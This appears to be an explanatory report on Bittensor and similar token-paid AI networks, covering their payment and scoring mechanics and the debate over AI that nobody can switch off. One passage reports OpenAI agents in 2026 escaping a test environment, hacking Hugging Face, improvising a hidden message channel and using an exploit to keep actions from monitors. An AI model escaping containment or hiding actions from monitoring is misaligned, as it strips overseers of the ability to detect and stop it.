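# Blockchain-incentivized AI networks built to resist shutdown and censorship

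## What these networks are and where they came from

A token-incentivized AI network pays participants in its own cryptocurrency to train, run or evaluate AI models. The participants use their own computers and mostly do not know one another. Bittensor, which Jacob Steeves and Ala Shaabana founded in 2019, is the largest such network. Its token, TAO, had a market value of about $2.4 billion in May 2026, according to Gaspar's study *State of Bittensor*. Gaspar is a strategist at the crypto brokerage FalconX and also owns a Bittensor data firm.

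Bittensor's backers give it a partly political purpose. According to the project description in Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, a disclosure filing for crypto investors, a handful of corporations build the leading models, and those models inherit their makers' values and interests. The description presents Bittensor as an alternative to them, as Bitcoin was to state money. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), a critical study from another decentralised-AI project, FLock.io, quotes Bittensor's white paper describing TAO as a censorship-resistant token. That claim is about payments, and whether anyone could stop the AI work itself depends on how the network's parts fit together.

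### Blockchains, tokens and mining

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. New entries are added in batches called blocks. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so an altered entry would no longer match the blocks that follow. Every blockchain needs a rule for who may add the next block. In Bitcoin, the first computer to solve a numerical puzzle adds the block and collects newly created bitcoins. This process, called mining, is permissionless, meaning that anyone who meets the technical requirements can take part without an operator's approval. Some other blockchains accept blocks only from machines on an approved list.

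A token is a unit of value recorded in such a ledger. Holders can send it to one another and, where an exchange lists it, sell it for ordinary money. A network with few customers can still pay for work because its software creates new tokens on a schedule and assigns them to participants, who can sell them to investors betting on the network's future. TAO copies Bitcoin's schedule, with a ceiling of 21 million tokens and a daily issue that halves at intervals. Weiss (2025) reported in *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer* that the first halving, on 15 December 2025, cut the issue from 7,200 to 3,600 TAO a day. At that day's price of $272, 3,600 TAO was worth almost a million dollars.

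Steeves traces the idea to 2015. He told Schwartz (2024), in *VCs are pouring hundreds of millions of dollars into Bittensor*, that Bitcoin's rewards had produced a bigger supercomputer than any government or corporation could build, and he wanted to use the same mechanism for AI. The analogy is imperfect because any computer can instantly check the solution to a Bitcoin puzzle, while the quality of a chatbot's answer is a matter of judgement. A network that pays for answers must therefore also pay participants to judge them.

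### The work that the networks pay for

An AI language model consists mainly of a very large file of numbers called weights. In pretraining, a program repeatedly guesses the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing and adjusts the weights based on its errors. Post-training then uses worked examples and graded attempts to turn this raw predictor into an assistant or a problem-solver. Using the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run inference without the developer's help. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the file for anyone to download.

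The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each fragment of training text, so training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. (FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second.) Several regulatory schemes use the FLOP total as a rough stand-in for how capable, and so how risky, a model may be.

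Strangers can divide inference among their machines fairly easily, since each request can be processed independently. Training is harder to divide because all the machines are updating one model and have to keep reconciling their changes.

### One request on Bittensor, from task to payment

Bittensor has a blockchain, Subtensor, and a set of separate markets, called subnets, each with its own task. For example, the owner of a subnet that supplies chatbot answers registers it on Subtensor and publishes a code repository that specifies what workers must do and how others must check their work. Learn Bittensor's *Understanding Subnets*, part of the project's official guide, calls these rules the incentive mechanism. The owner maintains them in the repository, off the chain.

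The workers are the subnet's miners. To become one, a person pays a registration fee on the chain and takes a slot, without anyone reviewing an application. A subnet has 256 slots by default, shared by miners and validators, and a newcomer to a full subnet replaces the lowest-ranked participant whose initial protection has expired, according to Bittensor's official documentation, *The network*.

A customer types a question into an app. Validators, the participants who score the miners, often run such apps themselves, so in this example the question goes first to a validator's server. The validator forwards it to a miner, which runs a model on its own graphics processors and sends back an answer. The validator passes the answer to the customer and scores it under the subnet's rules. These messages travel over ordinary internet connections. Subtensor, which adds a block every 12 seconds, records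 who participates and how they scored but does not run the model.

Scores accumulate over a fixed period, which Lui and Sun give as 360 blocks, or 72 minutes. The chain then applies a formula, Yuma Consensus, that merges the validators' scores and divides newly created tokens among miners, validators and the subnet's owner. A validator's scores count for more if it has more stake, meaning tokens locked behind it. Much of that stake can belong to other people, who delegate their tokens to a validator of their choice and receive part of its earnings after the validator takes a cut. Only the candidates with the most stake get a permit to validate, by default at most 128 in a subnet.

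The miner earns the subnet's own token, which the documentation calls alpha. Each subnet has a pool of TAO and alpha, and the ratio between the two sets the price. In Learn Bittensor's worked example, a pool of 1,000 TAO and 16,000 alpha makes one alpha worth 0.0625 TAO. A miner who had earned 100 alpha there could swap them for slightly less than 6.25 TAO, because the sale lowers the price, and then sell the TAO on an exchange. The miner's reward depends on the scores and the market for the tokens, whether or not the customer paid the app anything.

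The tasks vary widely. Learn Bittensor's *Questions and Answers* lists inference, training, prediction, storage and supplying computing power, and on Subnet 14 miners mine Bitcoin. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a press release from the organisers of a Bittensor conference in September 2026, describes a training run for an 8-billion-parameter model that cost $6,500 by its team's account, and a drug-discovery subnet whose candidate molecules had reached a laboratory. Bittensor is thus a payment system shared by many unrelated projects, and what is true of one subnet may not be true of another.

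### Bittensor since 2019

Polychain, a crypto venture capital firm, incubated Bittensor in 2019. The network launched in January 2021, according to a chronology by the Swiss outlet CVJ.CH. It had no advance token sale and no reserve for the founders, so at first the only way to get TAO was to mine it. Large investors still built up holdings. By April 2024, Polychain, Digital Currency Group and the fund dao5 together held about $350 million of TAO, a total calculated from figures that people familiar with the investments gave to Schwartz.

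The founders at first planned to attach their chain to Polkadot, a larger blockchain system. In March 2023 they chose an independent chain instead, and the first subnets opened on it that October. There were 32 by April 2024.

Once there were several subnets, the network needed a way to divide new TAO among them. Until early 2025 the 64 validators with the most stake decided, but their votes were weighted by stake, so a much smaller group effectively controlled the outcome. The dynamic TAO upgrade of 13 February 2025 replaced this vote with a market. Each subnet received its own token, TAO holders bought the tokens of subnets they believed in, and subnets with higher token prices received a larger share of new TAO. In November 2025 the developers replaced price with a measure of the net flow of TAO into or out of each subnet. A fairly small share of TAO is used to choose between subnets.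 According to data cited by Gaspar, only 21.3 percent of TAO was staked in particular subnets on 1 May 2026, compared with 49.6 percent in a general pool that spreads across all of them.

The number of subnets grew from 64 at the time of the upgrade to 128, the current limit, in 2026. Since September 2025, a new subnet can enter a full network only by replacing an existing one. Among subnets at least four months old, the network removes the one with the lowest average token price and refunds its token holders in TAO.

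No conventional company runs the network. The Rao Foundation develops the core software, and the Opentensor Foundation handles announcements, events and community programmes. Steeves and Shaabana resigned their executive posts at Opentensor in February 2026, and Blockworks lists Steeves as a core developer at Rao.

### Comparable projects

The most similar crypto projects are markets for computing power, such as Akash and Render. They also have tokens, but their customers rent machines and decide what to do with them. CVJ.CH places Bittensor one layer higher because its miners supply the AI work itself and others grade it.

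Another group of projects set out to train models on scattered machines. Kryś, Sharma and Egan estimated in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that the field's most prominent start-ups had raised about $145 million in total by mid-2025. These projects have since diverged.

Prime Intellect is the clearest commercial success among them, and it looks less and less like a token network. It made its name with INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on machines on different continents. In July 2026 it raised $130 million, almost as much as the whole field had a year before, from investors that included the venture arms of NVIDIA, Intel and Dell. SVDaily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) reports that it has more than 6,000 customers and, by the company's own count, over $100 million in annualised revenue from computing power and training tools. The article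 describes no role for a token in this business. The company also offers a software agent, Prime Agent, which was downloaded more than 300,000 times between August and October 2026, according to *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026).

Nous Research once ran a subnet on Bittensor but closed it. Its own training network, Psyche, uses the public blockchain Solana to coordinate the machines in a training run. Nous had raised about $50 million by mid-2025, and Gaspar describes a funding round that valued its token at $1 billion. That valuation is for a token investors expect, so it is not evidence that the people who do the training are already paid in one.

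Gensyn has a token, $AI, but has moved away from training. On 22 April 2026 it launched Delphi, a market where people bet on events and an AI model decides who has won (Gensyn, 2026). The project description in Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* now centres on these decisions. Gensyn's software makes a model give bit-for-bit identical results on any supported hardware, so anyone can check a decision by re-running it. A company affiliated with the project still builds models.

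Pluralis Research, the smallest of the four, had raised $7.6 million in venture funding by mid-2025. That figure dates from before its competitors changed course and is a poor guide to Pluralis's current position.

### Distributed, decentralised, and under nobody's control

Writers on the subject often use "distributed" and "decentralised" as synonyms, but Kryś and colleagues propose a distinction. In their usage, one central entity coordinates distributed training across several physically distant pools of computers, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre. Decentralised training runs on computers that a community contributes, and has no central coordinator. The techniques overlap, since both depend on methods that let distant machines exchange data less often. The two are very different for a government, because a company that trains in five data centres is still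 a single organisation that the government can locate and hold legally responsible.

The paper applies the second definition loosely. It gives INTELLECT-1 as an example of decentralised training because many parties in many places contributed to it, but it also says that no training protocol is yet fully decentralised. According to the paper, a run can remain centralised in two ways. All updates to the model may pass through a single server, or an organisation may assign the machines their tasks and monitor them. In a true peer-to-peer design, the machines would do both jobs among themselves, and the run would continue if any one of them dropped out.

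Three properties can each make a network harder to shut down, and part of the confusion comes from treating them as one. If many people own the hardware, an order to one of them removes only that person's share. If entry is open, replacements can join without anyone's permission. If no party controls the network, nobody can be ordered to halt all of it, because nobody has the power to do so.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. If a dozen universities pooled their computers and admitted no one else, the system would have many owners but closed entry. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, drew on about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, and anybody could join, but its organisers hand out the tasks and could end the work by sending no more. Open entry also doesn't guarantee many owners. Lui and Sun counted 121,567 wallets on Bittensor between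 March 2023 and February 2025, but a wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys, and one person can hold any number of wallets.

Bittensor lets anyone join as a miner, but it has a controlling party, at least for now, because its chain runs on proof of authority, under which only approved machines may add blocks. Individual subnets also combine open entry with control by one party. Anyone with enough graphics processors could help train Covenant-72B, a large language model that the subnet Templar completed in March 2026. But a single AI lab, Covenant, ran Templar, and in April the lab sold its subnet tokens and left Bittensor.

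## Three views of AI that no one can switch off

Covenant ran Templar, so it could end a training run there. Templar therefore had an off-switch, meaning a practical way for an identifiable party to stop an AI system's training or operation. The builders of token-incentivized networks want AI without one. Some AI governance researchers think this would be dangerous. Sceptics think the networks are too weak, or too centrally run, to justify either the builders' hopes or the researchers' fears.

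### The builders' case

In *Software That You Can't Shut Down*, a post on his blog AVC, the venture capitalist Fred Wilson imagines an AI that is better than people at teaching children to read. The authorities decide that only humans should do this job, outlaw the AI and block access to it. But if the AI is written in a smart contract, a program that a blockchain's computers store and execute, the ban fails, and the AI keeps running for as long as somebody somewhere maintains the chain. Wilson wants such software because authorities have tried to suppress alcohol, books about racism and sex between people who love each other, and he thinks powerful interests will be tempted to treat new technology the same way.

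Unlike Wilson's example, Bittensor runs its models on miners' own machines and uses its chain to record scores and payments. A model on Bittensor would therefore survive a ban only if enough miners kept serving it, even if the chain survived. Running a large model in a smart contract instead would normally require every computer on the chain to repeat the whole calculation, at enormous expense. Wilson also limits his claim to fully decentralised blockchains, and Bittensor's does not qualify because only approved machines can add blocks to it.

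Other backers care more about who can withdraw the code than about where it sits. In June 2026 the account TAO.com, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Top AI Shutdown Turns Into Bittensor's Biggest Pump In Months* describes as Bittensor's official one, wrote that "the off switch cannot belong to one hand". The account argued that once an economy depends on AI, no single vendor or country should control access to it. In The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*, Jake Brukhman, founder of the crypto investment firm CoinFund, said that corporations are highly susceptible to government pressure, so people who rely on a corporation's AI can use it only for as long as the company and its government allow. Steeves's hope of assembling more computing power than any government or corporation also matters, because a network that resisted every order would be of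 little use if its models were poor.

Illia Polosukhin co-founded the blockchain project NEAR and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the architecture behind modern language models. He wants AI models to run on strangers' computers. His design encrypts requests from end to end and uses secure enclaves, protected hardware that can show it ran the right code without exposing the data. He estimates the overhead at a few percent. The builders object to control by companies as well as states. Polosukhin, for example, opposes the restrictions that companies impose on their own models, and said that blocking a model's answers amounts to "trying to police the thought".

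### What the US government ordered in June 2026

Their main example is an order about two models from Anthropic, a leading American AI company. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards that block requests that might help an attacker, and Mythos has fewer.

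Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the company received a letter from the government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The government used an export control, which normally requires a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving a foreigner access within the United States can also count as an export. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

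The government ordered a ban on foreign nationals, and the company complied by shutting down access worldwide. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had jailbroken Fable, bypassing its safeguards, and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. These claims rest on the company's own tests, which it cited in its defence. The Trump administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to a headline carried in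 Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The standoff ended in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

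In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

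*Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?* (Jones, 2026) presents the shutdown and the jump in TAO's price that followed as the entire argument for decentralised AI. The episode supports Brukhman's point about corporations. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken but obeyed it the same day, so one letter to one company took a product away from users worldwide. But those users could still turn to Anthropic's older models and to its competitors. The settlement may matter more than the outage, because Anthropic promised to let the government test future models before release. Sobhan reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Both arrangements give officials influence over a model before the public has seen it.

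Bittensor's token, TAO, rose by as much as 30 percent within 12 hours of the shutdown and reached about $283 over the following days, according to The Defiant. By 18 June it had fallen to about $236, still up 11 percent on the week. The rise shows that investors found the story attractive, but it is no evidence that Bittensor could have offered Fable's users a replacement.

### Token holders and open weights

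Most of the people who drew this lesson from the suspension stood to gain from it. Barry Silbert, whom Weiss names among Bittensor's most prominent backers, runs Digital Currency Group, which already held a large amount of TAO in 2024. The token of Polosukhin's NEAR has a market value of about $2.9 billion, and Brukhman's firm invests in decentralised-training start-ups. TAO Daily's *The US Export Control on Fable 5 and Mythos* claims that no government can pull open models from decentralised networks, and forecasts that TAO will be worth either nothing or a four-figure sum.

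Such writers' financial interest is a reason to check what they leave out, especially about who controls their own networks. It doesn't make their argument wrong, and people outside the crypto business shared the worry. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the two models as a "kill switch". They wanted the European Union to secure its own supply of AI, which presumably could still be switched off, but from within Europe.

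The builders have more trouble answering the objection that open weights already exist. Anyone who wants a model that no government can withdraw can already download one and run it on their own hardware. Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who assumes that open-source models are less than a year behind the best. Brukhman himself points to open-weight models from Chinese labs that score within a few percentage points of the leaders on public benchmarks. These labs published their models without any token network. Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the crypto venture firm Dragonfly, therefore expects crypto to play a smaller part. It could help people run existing open models cheaply and privately, as the app Venice does with models such as DeepSeek.

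The builders can reply that this supply depends on the companies that provide it. Training a large model is expensive, and a company that has published its weights so far can withhold the next set. Kryś and colleagues, who don't share the builders' enthusiasm, also think that decentralised AI would matter more if the usual providers of open weights stopped releasing them. The files already in circulation would remain available, but those models would fall further behind every year. A network that trained its own models would not depend on these companies.

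The reply is sound, but it commits the builders to a much harder task than serving somebody else's model, which requires machines and a way to pay for them. To replace the companies as a source of new models, a network must also train a better model than the last open-weight one they released.

### The case for keeping an off-switch

Qureshi also sees a danger if these networks succeed, because cheap frontier AI without restrictions would give everyone, including hostile states, the means to mount cyberattacks. He compared such a model to a bazooka and said he did not want North Korea to have Mythos.

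Kryś and colleagues make a more general argument about what they call shutdownability. Other researchers have proposed that society should keep the option of halting a powerful model's training and use, in case somebody misuses it or it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. At present that option depends largely on hardware, because the biggest training runs have needed large data centres, which are easy to detect and belong to a few organisations. A true peer-to-peer network would leave an authority with no obvious party to hold responsible and no central machine to disconnect.

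The paper extends the argument to inference. It argues that stopping a model may still be possible after its developer publishes the weights, because running a large model for many users takes specialised chips that mostly sit in centralised clusters and cost more than most people can afford. A government can still act on those clusters. If a peer-to-peer network pooled enough smaller machines to do the same job, governments could lose this last point of intervention. According to the paper, the problem is worse with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

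Their other concern is proliferation, the spread of advanced capabilities to many more people. Decentralised training would be one cause, alongside better algorithms, more efficient hardware and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Post-training suits scattered machines particularly well because it can work with limited communication between them. A network could therefore contribute to proliferation by taking published weights and making them more capable, without pretraining a frontier model itself.

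Kryś and his co-authors propose to judge such networks by marginal risk, the danger that a technology adds beyond what people can already do without it. They do not conclude that governments should suppress the networks, and they write that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and society develops adequate defences. They also concede real benefits. Cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and whole countries from economic and political dependence on a few providers. Owners of private data, such as conversations or recordings from cars, could help train a model without handing the data to anyone, and countries could cooperate on a model while each kept its data at home. Kryś and his co-authors largely agree with the networks' builders about the danger of concentrated power.

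OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how an off-switch can be useful. In July, its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

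OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning, which is post-training on graded attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, partly because of separate evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later by its own count, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

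OpenAI could do this because it controlled the machines and could give all its staff the same instruction. Nobody would have that authority on an ownerless network. This is an inference from how such a network would be built, since the OpenAI incidents did not involve one. Participants could still switch off their own machines, but they would first have to learn of the danger and agree that it was real, and then give up their token income while others perhaps carried on.

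The same incident also shows the limits of an off-switch, because an owner with full authority to use it may not know that it is time to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had turned a software repository tool into an improvised message board, and later used a previously unknown flaw in the tool to reach the internet. OpenAI admitted that some of the warning signs could have triggered an earlier response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, later found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

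OpenAI's remedy is a stricter rule that gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false after the company's monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they don't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule works only if staff have the power to do so.

The June order gives the builders a better objection. The central control that let OpenAI halt its own agents also let the government remove Fable 5 over a weakness that, according to Anthropic, other models shared. In its statement protesting the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. On this view, the remedy for misuse of central control is a law governing its use. The builders will answer that a government can change its laws or ignore them. The choice between these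 positions depends on whether one expects more harm from abusive orders or from systems that nobody can stop, and the events of 2026 gave each side an example.

### Too weak or too centralised to matter

Some of the bluntest criticism comes from inside crypto, where people have little reason to talk the sector down. Jesus Rodriguez, who founded the crypto data firm Sentora and has built and sold AI companies, told The Defiant that he objected to the product, not the concept. In his view, the gap between decentralised models and those of the leading labs has widened, and the idea has never found a market. Qureshi's reasons are economic. Coordinating over the public internet puts scattered machines at a real disadvantage, and the labs own vast, expensive datasets that a crowd of volunteers cannot match. In June 2026 the whole crypto AI sector was worth about $22 billion, roughly 2 percent of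 Anthropic's valuation. Even that overstates its size, because the sector's largest token belongs to Chainlink, which is not a decentralised AI project.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that physical limits make it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. The chips in a training run must exchange updates constantly, and every connection between them adds a fixed delay. Over long distances even the speed of light becomes a constraint, since signals in optical fibre travel at only two-thirds of it. The problem grows each year because bigger models have more to exchange. Templar's Covenant-72B, completed after Erdil made this argument, showed that strangers can train a substantial model over the internet, but it does not refute his claim, which was about frontier models.

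The same article quotes the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who consider fears about hidden training overstated. They argue that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the computing power for a frontier model, even across several sites, and that governments can keep track of them. This argument concerns firms that split a run among their own buildings, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed training. It is less reassuring about a network of strangers, although they would also have to find a comparable amount of computing power.

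These networks are weak today, but they may not stay weak. As Transformer notes, reinforcement learning needs fewer updates between chips than pretraining does, so a shift towards it could make training across scattered chips easier, although Erdil cautions that researchers understand this kind of training less well. Even if a network always stays two years behind the leading labs, in two years it will have what they have now. If Mythos is too dangerous for general release in 2026, an equivalent model that nobody can withdraw could still be dangerous in 2028.

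Sceptics can reply that the network would add little to the danger, because defenders will by then have had two years with similar tools and some company will probably have published comparable weights before the network caught up. But this reply depends on companies continuing to release open weights. If they stop, the networks become both more valuable to the builders and more worrying to everyone who wants an off-switch.

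Other sceptics doubt that the networks are decentralised. Covenant AI's founder publicly called Bittensor a fraud when he walked out in April 2026, as Noda reported in *Bittensor's 'Decentralization Theatre' Crisis* (2026). If a few people can pause or redirect a network, its claim to resist shutdown is false, and it has the off-switch that Kryś and colleagues fear losing. The usual answer is that central control is temporary, and Kryś and colleagues list full decentralisation among the field's stated goals.

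For practical reasons, the stage may not be short. Bittensor's developers changed the rule for dividing new TAO among subnets twice in 2025, and a network that needs fixing this often needs someone with the power to fix it. People who worry about runaway AI may be glad that someone has that power. Each step toward giving it up would bring the builders closer to their aim but also remove a safeguard.

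### Training runs, running models and published weights

People who talk about stopping an AI may mean a training run in progress, a model or agent being served to users, or weights that somebody has already published. Each would have to be stopped in a quite different way.

A single organisation that coordinates a training run can halt it with an instruction, as OpenAI did in August and September. To halt a peer-to-peer run, an outside authority would have to remove machines faster than new ones joined, or disrupt the communication between them. Even then, participants with a recent copy of the half-trained model could use it or resume training later.

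A model in service answers requests on machines that somebody operates. In the June suspension, Anthropic stopped answering requests for Fable 5 but kept the weights, so it could restore the service on 1 July. The order cut off every user at once because none of them had a copy of the model. On Bittensor, several miners may run the same model, so an order to one would leave the others working. But their customers may all connect through a single app or validator, which an authority could try to close instead.

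Agents are harder to stop because they act on other people's systems. Switching off the model prevents new actions but doesn't undo earlier ones, so a program the agent installed on someone else's computer may keep running.

Published weights cannot be recalled, because a court can order a website to remove the file but cannot find every copy. The remaining options are to limit the hardware available for running the model at scale, for example through chip controls, or to build defences against what the model can do. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the government's letter of 12 June would have come too late.

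TAO Daily's claim that governments cannot pull open models from decentralised networks conflates two of these cases. Nobody can recall published weights, whether or not a token network exists. But the service that runs them may still be open to interruption, depending on who operates the machines and the apps people use to reach them. A token network's distinctive contribution would be a service or training run that can continue after losing any one operator.

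### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts that people can check. The builders assume that token rewards lead to good AI work. Miners earn tokens by satisfying a subnet's scoring rules, and if they can do so without producing anything customers want, a network may be impossible to stop and still not worth using. The payment system would then be a cause of Rodriguez's complaint about the product.

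Both the hope and the fear depend on how capable the models trained on these networks become. If strangers can train models close to the frontier, both Wilson's reading teacher and Qureshi's bazooka become plausible. If the gap with the frontier keeps widening, the networks will mostly serve models that companies chose to publish.

Establishing who controls these networks means naming who, if anyone, can pause Bittensor's chain, change the rules of a subnet or end a training run. The fact that new miners can join freely does not show whether anyone has these powers.

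A government that finds no owner to command could still act against the operators it can identify, the exchanges where the token trades, or the supply of chips. If these measures work, ownerless AI will be easier to stop than Wilson hopes and Kryś and colleagues fear. Otherwise, people will have to rely on defences against whatever the system does.

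## How tokens pay for AI work, and whether they pay for quality

Bittensor's payments depend on validators' scores, which reflect their opinions of a miner, and on token prices, which reflect investors' opinions of a subnet. Neither measures quality directly, so the payments reward good work only to the extent that those opinions match the quality of the work.

### Dividing a subnet's tokens

A young subnet creates up to one alpha per block for its participants, or up to 360 in a standard 72-minute scoring period. By default, 18 percent goes to the subnet's owner, 41 percent to the miners, and 41 percent to the validators and the people who have staked tokens with them. With that split, the miners together earn up to about 148 alpha per period.

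These percentages used to be fixed, but an owner can now change them within limits, according to Bittensor's *Emissions*. The owner can take at most 33 percent and validators at most 50 percent, while miners must get at least 33 percent, according to Bittensor's *Running a subnet*. An owner could therefore take as much as all the miners combined.

A subnet's payments don't prove that anyone there did any AI work, because the chain pays out even when no miner has done anything useful. If no miner earns a positive score in a period, the validators also collect the miners' share. If there are no valid scores at all, the chain pays according to stake.

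### Yuma Consensus step by step

Each validator scores every miner it has tested, and the chain rescales each validator's scores to add up to one. A validator's scores are weighted by its stake, which is the alpha staked with it in the subnet plus 18 percent of the TAO staked with it in the general pool.

Call validator i's share of the total stake Sᵢ, and its score for miner j Wᵢⱼ. For each miner the chain first finds a clipping point, Cⱼ. This is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded:

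Cⱼ = the largest w for which the validators with Wᵢⱼ ≥ w hold at least 0.5 of the stake

The chain then cuts every higher score down to that point:

Kᵢⱼ = min(Wᵢⱼ, Cⱼ)

It multiplies each clipped score by the validator's stake, adds up the results for each miner, and pays the miner its share of the total:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ Sᵢ × Kᵢⱼ

Mⱼ = Rⱼ / (the sum of R over all miners)

Suppose validators X, Y and Z score two miners, A and B. Z secretly owns B and gives B its entire score. The chain discards any score that a validator gives itself, but it can't detect when a validator and a miner belong to the same person.

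| Validator | Stake | Scores for A and B | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.40 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| Y | 0.35 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Z | 0.25 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 |

Only X, with 40 percent of the stake, gave A as much as 0.6. X and Y together hold 75 percent and both gave A at least 0.5, so A's clipping point is 0.5. B's is also 0.5, because Y and Z together hold 60 percent and both gave B at least that much. A's total is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.375, and B's is 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.46. B therefore receives 0.46 / (0.375 + 0.46), or 55.1 percent of the miners' pay, compared with 58.5 percent without clipping.

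Clipping removes only about a quarter of what Z added to B's share. If only X and Y had voted, a plain average weighted by stake would have given B 44.7 percent. Because clipping only lowers scores, Z's score for B falls from 1 to 0.5, while its score for A stays at 0.

Clipping fails altogether when Z holds a majority of the stake. If X, Y and Z have stakes of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.55 and their scores are unchanged, B's clipping point becomes 1 and A's becomes 0, because Z alone holds more than half of the stake. The chain then deletes X's and Y's scores for A as excessive, and B gets all of the miners' pay.

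### How validators earn their share

Validators earn through bonds, which work like shares in the miners they have scored. A validator's new bond with a miner is its part of the clipped, stake-weighted score that the miner received:

bᵢⱼ = Sᵢ × Kᵢⱼ / Rⱼ

The chain blends 10 percent of the new bond with 90 percent of the old one in each period, to produce a running bond, Bᵢⱼ. The validator's share of the validators' pay is then the sum of its bonds, each multiplied by that miner's share:

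Vᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ × Mⱼ

In the first example, once the bonds have settled, Z holds 25 percent of the stake but earns 15.0 percent of the validators' pay, while X earns 43.1 percent and Y 41.9 percent. If everyone leaves their earnings staked, Z's influence shrinks over time. In the second example, Z earns 73.3 percent on 55 percent of the stake, and X and Y earn 13.3 percent each, so the honest validators' influence shrinks instead.

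The formula would treat Z the same way if Z were honest, for example if Z alone had noticed that A was copying its answers from another miner. Yuma Consensus measures agreement among validators, so it penalises a validator who is right before the others as well as one who is lying.

The slow-moving bonds are meant to soften this, since a validator who backs a good miner early has more time to build a bond. But by default the chain applies a full penalty, calculating bonds from fully clipped scores. If validators with most of the stake have not yet scored a new miner, that miner's clipping point is zero, and the validator who discovered it builds no bond. Subnets can lower the penalty, and Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, a technical account of the rule, acknowledges that a full penalty may be undesirable for validators who explore.

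The same document reports simulations of how well the rule resists collusion. Each simulated network had 512 participants, 64 of them validators. An honest group with most of the stake faced a coalition that could score its own miners however it liked. To keep 60 percent of the stake, the honest group had to supply 60 percent of the useful work when scores did not vary at random. It had to supply 67 percent when the scores' standard deviation was a fifth of their average, and 73 percent when it was two fifths. The developers say real subnets usually fall between the last two cases.

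An attacker can therefore succeed with less than half of the stake. Where scores vary most, a coalition with 40 percent of the stake that does 30 percent of the useful work can gain a majority over time. Random variation in scores makes manipulation harder to detect, which is a particular problem for AI work because honest judges often disagree about its quality.

The simulations also help explain why validators earn as much as miners. When validators earned nothing, the honest group needed to supply 82 percent of the useful work instead of 73 percent. But equal pay also means that half of what miners and validators earn goes to judging the work.

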